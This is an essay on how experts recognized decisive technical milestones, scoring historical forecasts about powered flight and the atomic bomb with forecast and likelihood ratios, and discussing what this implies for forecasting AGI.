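# How experts recognized decisive technical milestones in past technologies, and what this implies for AI

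## What a decisive milestone is and how forecasts can be scored

A decisive milestone in the history of a technology is a result or demonstration after which informed people conclude that a major capability is achievable and near. One example is the nuclear chain reaction that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Physicists on the American bomb project could then plan around a self-sustaining reaction in uranium, which until that point had only been calculated.

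Many people want to know whether artificial intelligence (AI) has passed a decisive milestone, or will pass one early enough for people to act on it. Most of the evidence about how well people recognize such milestones comes from older technologies, because their outcomes are known. Using that evidence requires a few terms and a little arithmetic.

### Terms

An *insider* is someone with working knowledge of the leading effort. Fermi's colleagues in Chicago were insiders. An equally able physicist outside the secret project was also an expert, but knew far less about how close it was to success.

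The *endpoint* of a forecast is the event it is about, such as a first working example, a useful product or wide use. For the airplane, reasonable endpoints include the first controlled flight with a pilot aboard and the first regular passenger service, which came at least a decade later.

People can misread a demonstration in two ways. A *false alarm* is a demonstration that people take as a sign that a capability is imminent, but the capability does not arrive near the expected time. In January 1954 an IBM computer in New York translated some sixty Russian sentences into English, and its sponsors talked of solving machine translation within three to five years. Twelve years later a committee advising the US government found that machine translation was still slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators. A *missed signal* is a demonstration that was a real sign of a coming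 capability, but most experts ignored or disbelieved it, as happened with the Wright brothers' flights of 1903.

### Whether it is possible, when it works, when it matters

The 1954 program did translate, which gave its audience some evidence that a computer could handle language at all, but they also inferred from it a date for a finished product. This is a common mistake. Whether a technology is possible, when it will first work and when it will matter are separate questions. A demonstration can quickly show that a technology is possible while barely changing the best estimate of when it will be widely used.

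In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish three stages for AI: when a system with some capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it is deployed in widely used products; and when it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. These stages can be far apart, as in American manufacturing, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electric power. But the report warns against assuming that AI will repeat the old delays, since ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

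Separating these questions resolves some disagreements. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment until 2045 may both be right.

### Scoring a date

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts reaching ten or more years ahead and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. Some were precise enough to score, such as a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would be 380 parts per million by 2000, which can be compared with the measurement. But a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988 didn't specify how accurate a reliable one is. Another 1964 forecast was that there would be "high-IQ machines" by 2000,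 and Muehlhauser wondered whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count.

Where a forecast does name an endpoint and a date, one number describes how it turned out. The *forecast ratio* is the time the endpoint actually took divided by the time forecast, both counted from the date of the forecast:

forecast ratio = (year it happened − year of the forecast) ÷ (year predicted − year of the forecast)

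A ratio of 1 is exact. Above 1, the endpoint came later than forecast, and below 1 it came sooner. Some invented cases:

| Forecast made in | Endpoint predicted for | What happened | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 1960 | arrived in 1975 | 25 ÷ 10 = 2.5 |
| 1950 | 1960 | arrived in 1955 | 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5 |
| 1990 | 2010 | still absent in 2026 | more than 36 ÷ 20 = 1.8 |
| 2024 | 2034 | still absent in 2026 | more than 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 |

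The ratios in the last two rows are lower bounds because the endpoints have not yet arrived. The endpoint of the 1990 forecast will take at least 36 years, so its final ratio will be at least 1.8. That bound will reach 2 if the endpoint has not arrived by 2030, and it will keep rising until the endpoint arrives, if it ever does. Leaving such cases out of an average until they resolve would exclude the slowest technologies and make the forecasters look better than they were. Treating 1.8 as the final ratio would cause a smaller error in the same direction. The bound for the 2024 forecast is still too low to be informative.

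Another way to score forecasts is to count hits and misses. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred innovations that they thought very likely in the last third of the twentieth century. A panel of technologists and futurists later judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, according to *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). A count like this can cover a large and varied set of forecasts, but it ignores the size of each miss. An invention that arrived in 2001 counts as a failure, just like one that never arrives.

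The ratio penalizes the same error more heavily in a short forecast. An error of one year scores 2 in a one-year forecast but 1.05 in a twenty-year forecast, so the length of the forecast should be reported beside the ratio. Length also affects accuracy. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. A flat statement that something is impossible contains no date, so it has no ratio and can only be scored as right or wrong.

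Confidence is harder to score because, as Muehlhauser found, forecasters seldom put a number on how sure they were. A date in a newspaper interview might be the speaker's best guess, or an early date the speaker thought barely possible. Aird (2020) argues in *Failures in technology forecasting?* that a scientist who gives an event a 10% chance may still have been right in a sense if it happens, since one in ten such events should happen, and that only a wider and fairly drawn sample of the same person's predictions would show this. A single ratio therefore cannot separate poor judgment from bad luck. Several forecasts that all miss in the same direction are better evidence of poor judgment, though less so if the forecasters were copying one another.

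### How much a milestone proves

Forecasts are scored in hindsight, against a known date. Someone watching a demonstration as it happens can use the *likelihood ratio* to decide how far to change their mind. This ratio is how much more probable the milestone is if the capability is near than if it is far.

likelihood ratio = P(milestone, if the capability is near) ÷ P(milestone, if it is far)

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a probability, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds to hold after the milestone are the odds held before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

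Two observers can agree on how strong a milestone is as evidence, update correctly, and still disagree widely. Suppose one gives a capability a 20% chance of arriving within ten years (odds of 1 to 4), while a skeptic gives it 1% (1 to 99). They then see a milestone that both consider three times as likely if the capability will arrive within ten years as if it won't. Multiplying their odds by this likelihood ratio moves the first observer to 3 to 4, or about 43%, and the skeptic to 3 to 99, or about 3%.

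A demonstration's likelihood ratio does not depend on how impressive it looks. If a spectacular result would have appeared at about this time whether or not the larger capability was close, its ratio is near 1 and it should not change anyone's forecast. A dull laboratory measurement has a high ratio if it would have been very unlikely unless the remaining obstacles were small. Nobody can measure the ratio directly for something that happens once, so observers have to estimate it. Their estimates differ, which is part of why some writers hold that there will never be a clear alarm for AI.

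### Hindsight and selection

Knowing how a technology turned out distorts people's judgment of how strong a sign each of its milestones was. This makes it harder to use history to get better estimates.

In the original experiments on this *hindsight bias*, Fischhoff (*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, 1975, reprinted 2003) gave students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked for the probability of each of four outcomes. Some students read only the passage, while four other groups also read a sentence reporting the outcome. The sentence was false for three of these four groups. In one version, students told no outcome gave a British victory a probability of 34%, compared with 57% among those told that the British had won. Students told, falsely, that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38%, compared with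 21% among those told no outcome. Across six versions of the experiment, students told an outcome gave it a higher probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

Fischhoff also expressed this as a likelihood ratio. Telling readers that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds they gave it based on the same facts. When he told another group of students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, the average shift was still 9.2 points. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students who believed the British had won gave much more weight to a line about British officers learning caution after sharp reverses than students who believed the Gurkhas had won.

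Hindsight also distorts people's memories of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how probable various results were, and some weeks or months later asked them to recall their answers. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the things they believed had happened. A scientist's memoir can be distorted in the same way, because it too is written from memory after the outcome is known.

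Attempts to replicate the 1975 study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists one success, from 2021 with 890 participants, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The idea of hindsight bias does not depend on that one design, since more than 800 scholarly papers had dealt with it by 2012, but the size of the effect in any given setting is uncertain. Whatever its size, it takes little effort to guard against the bias by using forecasts from letters, minutes, reports and newspapers written before the outcome, and treating later recollections as weaker evidence.

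Selection is the other problem, and old documents do not solve it. Failed technologies leave fewer famous stories, and fewer people look for their papers. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney's complaint that historians drag "into prominence the forces which have triumphed". Writers with a case to make also choose examples that support it. Muehlhauser observes that those who think long-range forecasting works list a few prescient forecasts, while those who think it hopeless list a few that failed badly. Aird likewise objects to arguments built on the famous failures of eminent scientists, because those failures are not a fair sample of eminent scientists' predictions.

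Selection especially distorts likelihood ratios. Suppose eight out of ten celebrated inventions had a striking demonstration in the decade before they arrived. That gives only the numerator of the ratio. If eighty out of a hundred forgotten inventions had an equally striking demonstration and then failed, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the demonstration was worthless as a signal. Studying only successes can't reveal this. For that reason, fusion power, driverless cars and code-breaking quantum computers should be studied alongside flight and fission, since each has had real milestones but is late or unfinished. Including them is only a partial remedy because they are famous too.

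A fair comparison needs the same four facts about every case: what the demonstration showed, whom it convinced, what date those people inferred from it, and what then happened. If they named no date, their forecast can't be scored on timing, only on whether they were right that the technology would arrive.

### The disputed endpoint in AI

In most of these arguments, the endpoint for AI is *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions differ, and forecast dates vary with the definition used.

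The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives one of the more exact definitions of AGI: a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. In April and May 2026, the median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

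Four months later, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither man specified a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), makes the same complaint about the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. Its October 2026 edition ends its list of predictions with the words "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his own predictions every year, but the report doesn't define AGI, so no one can compute a forecast ratio for this one.

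The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labor was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of that 69-year gap to a real difference, since automating all labor requires deployment as well as capability, but they also count it as a framing effect. People who agree on the facts may still disagree about whether a milestone has been reached. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), when researchers reported "sparks" of general intelligence in a language model in 2023, both sides largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted.

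Even with a shared definition, experts would still disagree about a lot. Sarma et al. find that even colleagues with similar training and the same evidence often disagree widely about when AGI will come. They differ over whether scaling up current systems will be enough or new designs are needed, and over how much AI will speed up its own development once it can do research.

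## Powered flight, 1901 to 1919: a working machine that experts ignored

Wilbur and Orville Wright, bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, made the first controlled flights in a powered airplane in December 1903. By October 1905 they could stay up for half an hour. Most of the scientists, officers and editors who heard of this did not believe it until 1908, which makes the airplane a standard example of a missed signal. The brothers knew better than anyone how close they were to building a working machine, but even they forecast badly when they tried to look a decade ahead.

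### Wilbur's fifty years

When he accepted a medal in Paris on 5 November 1908, Wilbur Wright said he had told Orville in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years". People now repeat the remark in arguments about how soon AI will arrive. Aviation Quotations, an online collection, gives the speech as its source. The brothers first flew in 1903, two years after the forecast, so the forecast ratio (actual wait divided by predicted wait) is 2 ÷ 50 = 0.04.

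The speech was a recollection, though, and accounts vary. In another, which the magazine *Flying* dates to about a decade after the event, Wilbur wrote that he had predicted flight would not come "within our lifetime". Orville remembered "Not within a thousand years". Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* compares such phrases to the fish that got away, which grows with each retelling. Wilbur was much less pessimistic in public in 1901. That September, a month after the gloomy trip home, he told engineers in Chicago in his paper *Some Aeronautical Experiments* that the difficulties concerned the wings, the power, and balancing and steering, and that two of these were "already to a certain extent solved". His fifty-year prediction may have reflected a bad mood rather than a considered estimate.

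The novelist H. G. Wells, who had no part in the work, wrote in the same year that a successful airplane would fly "very probably before 1950". His date was almost the same as Wilbur's, but Wells was right because he gave it as the latest date.

Wilbur was gloomy because the brothers' 1901 glider had performed so poorly. The Project Gutenberg edition of their own accounts, *The Early History of the Airplane* (2008), describes how they designed it from published tables of air pressure and nearly doubled its wing area to be safe, but the lift still fell far short of the calculation. When the pilot twisted the wings to raise one side, that side also sometimes dropped instead. Octave Chanute, an engineer and historian of flying machines who visited their camp in North Carolina, assured them that nobody had done better. This was little comfort, because it meant that everyone in the field was working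 from bad numbers.

### What changed by 1903

That autumn the brothers measured the lift of model wings in a small wind tunnel and tabulated the results for nearly fifty shapes, at angles from 0 to 45 degrees in steps of 2.5. They almost doubted one odd result, that the pressure on a flat square plate was greater at 30 degrees to the wind than at 45. To check it, they built a weathervane with two plates set 80 degrees apart, so that each plate would be at 40 degrees when the vane pointed straight into the wind. The vane swung aside until the plates stood at about 30 and 50 degrees, as it should if their table was right.

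They used these tables to shape their 1902 glider and gave it a movable rudder that worked with the twisting of the wings. Along with the front elevator, these now let the pilot control pitch, roll and yaw. In September and October they made nearly a thousand glides, several of more than 600 feet and some against a wind of 36 miles an hour.

This was the decisive milestone for the Wrights. Orville later wrote that the glider had confirmed their control system and laboratory work, so they felt able to calculate a new machine's performance in advance. Wilbur was more guarded at the time, telling a friend in December 1902 that they were planning a larger machine and that "if all goes well the next step will be to apply a motor".

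The Wrights then calculated that they needed eight horsepower. The engine companies they wrote to had nothing suitable, so the brothers built their own engine, which gave twelve. Marine engineers had only rules of thumb for propellers, so the brothers treated a propeller as a wing traveling in a spiral and calculated its shape. Their propeller turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than earlier experimenters had achieved. Chanute then alarmed them by remarking that machinery usually lost about 20% of its power in transmission. They had allowed 5%, and the difference would have used up their whole surplus. Wilbur wrote to Chanute on 28 December 1903 that indoor thrust tests had settled the matter, showing "plenty of power".

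The Wright brothers' first attempt, on 14 December 1903, would have looked like a failure to anyone else. The machine ran down a slope, rose too steeply, stalled and came down after three and a half seconds, breaking several parts. But the engine, the launching track and the controls had all worked, and because the brothers already knew the thrust and the lift, even this short flight was strong evidence that they would succeed. Wilbur wrote before the next trial that "there is now no question of final success" (*Letters from Wilbur Wright*). The next day their father received a telegram that ended "success assured keep quiet" (Milton Wright's diary, December 1903).

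### The flights of 1903 to 1905

On 17 December they made four flights. The first lasted 12 seconds and covered about 120 feet. The last lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet against a wind of about 20 miles an hour. Five local people watched. After the last flight, a gust wrecked the machine.

In 1904 the brothers moved to a pasture near Dayton, where they made flights of several minutes but found that the new machine sometimes rolled over in a turn and would not recover. They fixed this only at the end of September 1905. Within days they were flying for half an hour at a time and, as *American Heritage* describes, banking, circling and making figures of eight. Their longest flight was 24 miles. After 5 October they did not fly again until May 1908. The 1903 flights had shown that an airplane was possible, but the brothers did not have a useful machine until 1905, and governments turned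 that machine down.

### The army, the press and Simon Newcomb

On 18 January 1905 the Wrights offered their machine to the US government through their congressman. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The First Airplane Offer* recounts that his staff forwarded the letter to the War Department, which took it for the work of a crank. The reply, reproduced by Dayton History Books, said that the Army's Board of Ordnance and Fortification had received many requests for money to develop flying machines and would consider none until the inventor had reached "the stage of practical operation without expense to the United States". On 27 October, three weeks after the Wrights' last long flights, the board responded to another approach by declining to act until a machine had shown in "actual operation" that it could fly level and carry an operator. The board had reason to be cautious because the War Department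 had paid for an airplane by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, and its failures in late 1903 had brought ridicule in Congress.

Newspapers were no quicker to recognize the achievement. About a dozen reporters came to the Dayton pasture in 1904, saw the machine slide off the end of its track, and lost interest. The Wrights recalled that when the reporters later heard of flights lasting several minutes, they were unimpressed because airships had flown for longer and they saw no essential difference. In January 1906 the engineering supplement of the London *Times* called all attempts at artificial flight "foredoomed to failure from the engineering standpoint". In February the Paris edition of the *New York Herald* wrote that the Wrights were "either fliers or liars".

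The astronomer Simon Newcomb had a more careful argument. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901) he imagined two flying machines of the same design, one twice the size of the other in every dimension. The larger has eight times the volume and so eight times the weight, but only four times the wing area. Each square foot of its wing must therefore carry twice as much, which gives small machines the advantage. Newcomb concluded that the first successful flyer would be a watchmaker's work, able to carry nothing heavier than an insect, and that carrying a man would take "some new metal or some new force". In October 1903 he added that an airplane that stopped in the air would fall as a dead mass. A 1906 collection of his essays still treated the case against long flights as proved.

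Newcomb's scaling law is correct, but it only shows that size has some limit. Finding that limit takes measurements of lift and engine weight, which the Wrights had and Newcomb lacked. Lift also rises with the square of speed, so a heavier machine can fly by going faster. Gliders with wings of ordinary wood and cloth had been carrying men since the 1890s, and their flights also showed that a pilot could glide down if the engine stopped.

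Chanute made the same mistake despite his working knowledge of flight. He had watched the Wrights' gliders and knew of the December flights, yet on 30 December 1903 he used the same law to argue that airplanes would stay small, carry few passengers and never be commercial carriers. Newcomb did not rule out every kind of flight. Today in Science History quotes him in October 1903 as thinking it quite likely that people in the new century would find natural forces to carry them between continents faster than a bird.

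### Le Mans, August 1908

French aviators had their own reasons to doubt the Wrights, since they were trying to build the first airplane themselves. In November 1907, after the French pilot Henri Farman made a promising flight, Ernest Archdeacon of the Aéro-Club de France said he "more and more" doubted that the Wrights had flown first, according to the notes to a letter from Chanute to Wilbur. On 8 August 1908, Archdeacon was in the crowd near Le Mans for Wilbur's first public flight in France. According to Dayton History Books, he was still sure before takeoff that it would fail.

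After Wilbur flew, Archdeacon publicly withdrew the charge of bluffing and said he was glad to be among the first to make amends. By November, so many French officers and officials wanted rides that Wilbur had fallen behind in training pilots. He wrote to Chanute from Le Mans, attributing the warmth to a "reaction from former abuse."

Wilbur's control of his airplane was probably what changed French minds. He could bank and turn at will, and people who had struggled to turn an airplane could see how far ahead he was. The length of his flights can't have been the reason, because *Pushing the Envelope*, a history of the Wrights' 1908 season, describes the early ones as lasting about two minutes, and the French pilot Léon Delagrange had flown more than ten miles that June.

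American opinion had begun to change earlier. In December 1907 the Army asked for bids for a flying machine, and it later bought the Wrights' for $25,000 plus a $5,000 speed bonus (*The Army's Specification No. 486*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). After the brothers resumed flying in North Carolina in May 1908, *Scientific American* wrote that there could be "no further doubt" of their claims, according to a U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission chronology.

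### Why it took almost five years

Historians disagree about how much the Wrights were to blame for the delay. *The Wrights*, a short account by The Henry Ford museum, attributes the doubts to their secrecy. Fred Kelly, the brothers' authorized biographer, argued instead in *They Wouldn't Believe* (1955) that people simply could not believe that men had flown, and that journalists later used secrecy as an excuse for having missed the story.

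Letters from the time show that the Wright brothers were secretive. Nine days after the first flights, Wilbur refused to give a magazine editor detailed descriptions or pictures of the machine. In January 1904 their friend Chanute complained that the brothers had "grown very secretive", according to the notes to another of Wilbur's letters. On 8 December 1905 Wilbur wrote to Chanute that he still hoped to sell the invention "as a strict secret". The brothers also stopped flying for a long period, which left doubters with no flights to watch.

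But some evidence also supports Kelly. The 1905 flights took place beside busy roads, with electric streetcars passing every hour and several hundred people watching. That winter the Wrights sent accounts to European journals and gave a French editor a list of witnesses, as the notes to Wilbur's correspondence with Chanute show. They also offered France a machine for one million francs, payable only after it had flown fifty kilometers within an hour in front of French officials. The French sent an envoy in the guise of a private buyer. Wilbur wrote in another letter to Chanute that he suspected the disguise was meant to save face if the brothers proved to be "fakes".

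Distance mattered less than either of these. Europeans had invited the Wrights to demonstrate their machine, but Historic Wings' *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance* (2016) notes that the brothers took more than another two years to ship one to France. A British army officer had visited them in Dayton in October 1904, so anyone who wanted to make the journey could have done so.

Secrecy explains why experts at a distance stayed unconvinced, but it doesn't explain why buyers did, since they could have made payment depend on a successful flight. The buyers started out thinking that a working airplane was very unlikely. Smithsonian Education's *The Flight Forebears* quotes Wilbur as saying in 1909 that people used flight as the "standard of impossibility". A letter claiming success did little to change the buyers' minds, because inventors who could not fly wrote such letters too.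 A flight in front of competent judges would have made them much more confident, but neither side arranged one until 1908.

### Forecasts once flight was public

Wilbur made at least two predictions in January 1908, though he later told his Paris audience that his mistake of 1901 had made him avoid all prediction ever since. In a letter to Chanute on 1 January, he held to his view that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. He also recalled that Archdeacon and two other aviation pioneers in France had predicted two years earlier that France would surpass the Wrights within three months. In another letter to Chanute on 16 January, he predicted that governments would each spend many times $200,000 on flying machines within fifteen years.

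The five-year forecast is hard to score. Twelve days after Wilbur restated it, Farman flew a one-kilometer circuit. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* describes this as the first circular flight of that length, though the Wrights had flown much farther in circles in 1905. Louis Blériot's crossing of the English Channel on 25 July 1909 was a clearer success. But by then French designers had watched Wilbur fly for months and newspapers had printed drawings of his machine, so nobody could say how long an independent solution would have taken.

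The Channel flight was about 23 miles, which the Wrights' 1905 machine could already have covered. Crossing the Atlantic was much harder. In March 1909 Wilbur said that no airship would ever fly from New York to Paris, because no known motor could run for four days without stopping. Aviation Quotations argues that he meant balloons with engines, but people then called airplanes "airships" too, and flying some 3,600 miles in four days requires a speed of about 38 miles an hour, close to that of his own airplane. He was probably assuming that engines and speeds would stay as they were in 1909. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a converted bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, and in 1927 Charles Lindbergh flew from New York to Paris.

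Some forecasts with clear enough endpoints to score:

| Forecast | Made in | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| France will surpass the Wrights within three months (Archdeacon and others) | early 1906 | not by early September 1908 | ratio of about 10 or more |
| Governments will each spend many times $200,000 on flying machines within 15 years (Wilbur Wright) | January 1908 | the major powers did so by the First World War | right |
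| Nobody will ever fly from New York to Paris (Wilbur Wright) | March 1909 | Lindbergh, 1927 | wrong |
| An airplane is unlikely ever to carry more than five or seven passengers (Waldemar Kaempfert, *Scientific American*) | June 1913 | a Russian airplane carried 16 people in February 1914 | wrong |
| Airliners will carry hundreds of passengers from London to New York in 20 years (Claude Grahame-White and Harry Harper) | 1914 | Boeing 747, 1970 | ratio of 56 ÷ 20 = 2.8 |

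The pessimists mostly assumed that airplanes would stay as they were. Grahame-White and Harper expected rapid improvement and were right about what would come, but they expected it much too early. Neither group was a fair sample of opinion, because collectors of quotations favor striking errors. Some well-known quotations are also poorly sourced. For example, the source for the French general Ferdinand Foch's supposed 1911 remark that airplanes were toys of no military value is a popular history from 2012.

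Officials disagreed about the airplane's military value. The British Admiralty told the Wrights in March 1907 that airplanes would have no practical use for the navy. In its report for 1908, the Russian War Ministry judged airplanes unsuitable for the present but expected them to play a tremendous role later. Italy used airplanes for scouting and bombing in Libya in 1911, and within a few years every major army had them.

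The Wrights foresaw the military market but misjudged what airplanes would do to war. In a June 1917 letter reprinted in Smithsonian Education's *Flight's Future*, Orville wrote that he and Wilbur had expected their invention to make further wars practically impossible, because no government could hope to win by surprise. He now thought that airplanes did let each side watch the other, but that the result was a stalemate that could last for years.

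## Nuclear fission and the atomic bomb, 1933 to 1945: forecasts that came close

The scientists who set dates for the atomic bomb were far more accurate than the people who had done so for the airplane. In May 1941, before anyone had achieved a nuclear chain reaction, an American committee wrote that one might come within 18 months and that bombs were unlikely before 1945. The chain reaction came two weeks after the 18-month mark, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945. But only eight years before the committee's report, the world's leading nuclear physicist had ridiculed the idea of using atomic energy, and several eminent colleagues had agreed with him.

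When a neutron, a particle with no electric charge, strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split into two large pieces, a process called *fission*. Each fission releases two or three new neutrons and about 200 million electron volts of energy, while even the most energetic chemical reactions release only a few electron volts. If on average more than one of the new neutrons splits another nucleus, the number of fissions multiplies in a *chain reaction*. Neutrons escape through the surface of the uranium, and a small lump loses a larger share of them because it has more surface for its volume. The reaction can therefore grow only in a lump above a certain size, the *critical mass*. Newcomb had used the same relation between surface and volume to argue against the airplane.

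Only one kind of uranium atom, uranium-235, splits easily, and it makes up just 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. The two are chemically identical, so *isotope separation* has to repeatedly exploit a tiny difference in weight. The cost of a bomb was roughly the critical mass multiplied by the cost of separating each kilogram, and in 1939 nobody had a good estimate of either.

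### From moonshine to fission

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting in Britain that anyone who thought atomic energy usable "with our present knowledge" was "talking moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a study of how people reacted to the discovery of fission, explains his reasoning. At the time, physicists split nuclei by firing protons at them. Each lithium nucleus that split released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in a hundred million caused a split. With protons of one million electron volts, the experiment therefore used about six million times as much energy as it released.

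Rutherford gave no date, so his remark has no forecast ratio, and it was true because he limited it to the knowledge of the time. He was also less certain than he sounded. Around 1930 he had told the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the country's defense. In 1936 he said that slow neutrons opened new possibilities if someone could find a way to produce them using little energy. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr was more pessimistic that year, saying that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more distant the goal seemed. In January 1939 an official of the US National Bureau of Standards still classed atomic energy as "possible, but unattainable practically".

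Some eminent people disagreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted explosive nuclear chain reactions when he accepted his Nobel Prize in 1935. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had already predicted success in 1924, though only after people had traveled to the moon. According to Badash and colleagues, the optimists were counting on improvements to known processes, and hardly anyone imagined a new one that would break off large pieces of a heavy nucleus.

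Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934, when Enrico Fermi's team in Rome bombarded it with neutrons but thought they had made new, heavier elements. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that the chemist Ida Noddack suggested the right explanation almost at once. She offered no proof, and her paper had little influence.

Meanwhile, Rutherford's remark had bothered Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin for London. On a walk there he realized that an element that absorbed one neutron and released two could sustain a chain reaction. He applied for patents from 1934 and assigned the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, but he couldn't find the element. Szilard had believed in a chain reaction longer than anyone, but after beryllium and indium had both failed, he gave up and wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw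 the patent. That same month in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Over Christmas, Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split. This process, fission, would make Szilard's chain reaction work.

Any laboratory with a neutron source could check fission for itself, whereas people who doubted the Wrights had to wait for a public flight. Three American laboratories had done so by 28 January 1939, two weeks after Frisch's experiment in Copenhagen. In Berkeley, Luis Alvarez read the news during a haircut and left before the barber had finished. His colleague Robert Oppenheimer first offered a proof that fission was impossible. A few hours later he saw the electrical pulses from it on a screen, and as Alvarez remembered it, he was soon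 talking about power and bombs. At Columbia University, John Dunning wrote "Here is real atomic energy!" in his laboratory notebook on 25 January, and the next day he noted that if fission released new neutrons, they could keep the reaction going.

### Szilard, Fermi and the ten percent

Szilard, by now in New York, wanted physicists to keep Germany from learning of any evidence of those neutrons. Early in 1939 he asked Isidor Rabi of Columbia to propose this to Fermi, who had moved there from Rome. As Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi answered "Nuts!", and Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction would follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it".

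Szilard told this story many years later, so the exact figure may be unreliable. If Fermi did say ten percent, the outcome alone doesn't prove him wrong, though the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later cited the episode as evidence that leading scientists can misjudge what they are about to build. Szilard himself thought that he and Fermi had disagreed about what to do, which they could have done even if both had put the chance at ten percent. Both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

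Experiments soon showed that fission releases neutrons. Szilard borrowed $2,000 and rented a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in a single afternoon. Fermi also found them, with a different experiment. Both teams held back their papers while they argued about secrecy. Fermi wanted to publish but accepted a majority vote against it. After Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published the same discovery on 18 March, the Columbia teams published too. On 22 April the Paris team estimated 3.5 neutrons per fission; the true figure is about 2.5.

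Governments reacted more strongly to that number than they had to the discovery of fission. Two days later, a pair of Hamburg chemists wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive. On 26 April a British minister asked other departments to secure Belgium's uranium, and on 29 April German officials held a secret conference.

But few physicists expected a bomb soon. Bohr told colleagues at Princeton that month that it "would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb". In London, George Thomson gave a power source an even chance and an explosive a much smaller one. Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, thought nobody could make a bomb. Badash and colleagues conclude that nuclear physicists in 1939 mostly saw the weapon as a problem for the next generation. They accepted that it might be possible but set the date too late, the opposite of the mistake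 that the sponsors of machine translation made in 1954.

### A pound instead of tons

In May 1939 Francis Perrin, an associate of Joliot-Curie, estimated the critical mass at 44 tons, or 13 tons with a surrounding layer to reflect neutrons back. Either was too heavy for any airplane to carry. Early in 1940 Frisch, by then in Birmingham, and his host Rudolf Peierls brought the date forward by calculating how much uranium a bomb would need if the uranium-235 were nearly pure.

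*The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* first explained why a bomb that relied on slow neutrons would produce an explosion little stronger than an ordinary one. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily, but each takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to reach its next nucleus. In that time the hot uranium would expand and let the neutrons escape. In pure uranium-235, fast neutrons would be enough to sustain a chain reaction, and the number of neutrons would grow about 2.7-fold every four billionths of a second. If the metal held together, a chain reaction started by one neutron could split a kilogram in about a fifth of a millionth of a second.

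For the critical mass, they needed the average distance that a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus:

distance = 1 ÷ (nuclei per cubic centimeter × target area of one nucleus)

Nobody had measured the target area that a uranium-235 nucleus presents to fast neutrons, so Frisch and Peierls assumed 10⁻²³ square centimeters. With about 3.8 × 10²² nuclei in each cubic centimeter, a neutron would travel an average of 2.6 centimeters before hitting one. The critical radius was 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimeters, which gave a ball of uranium-235 weighing about 600 grams.

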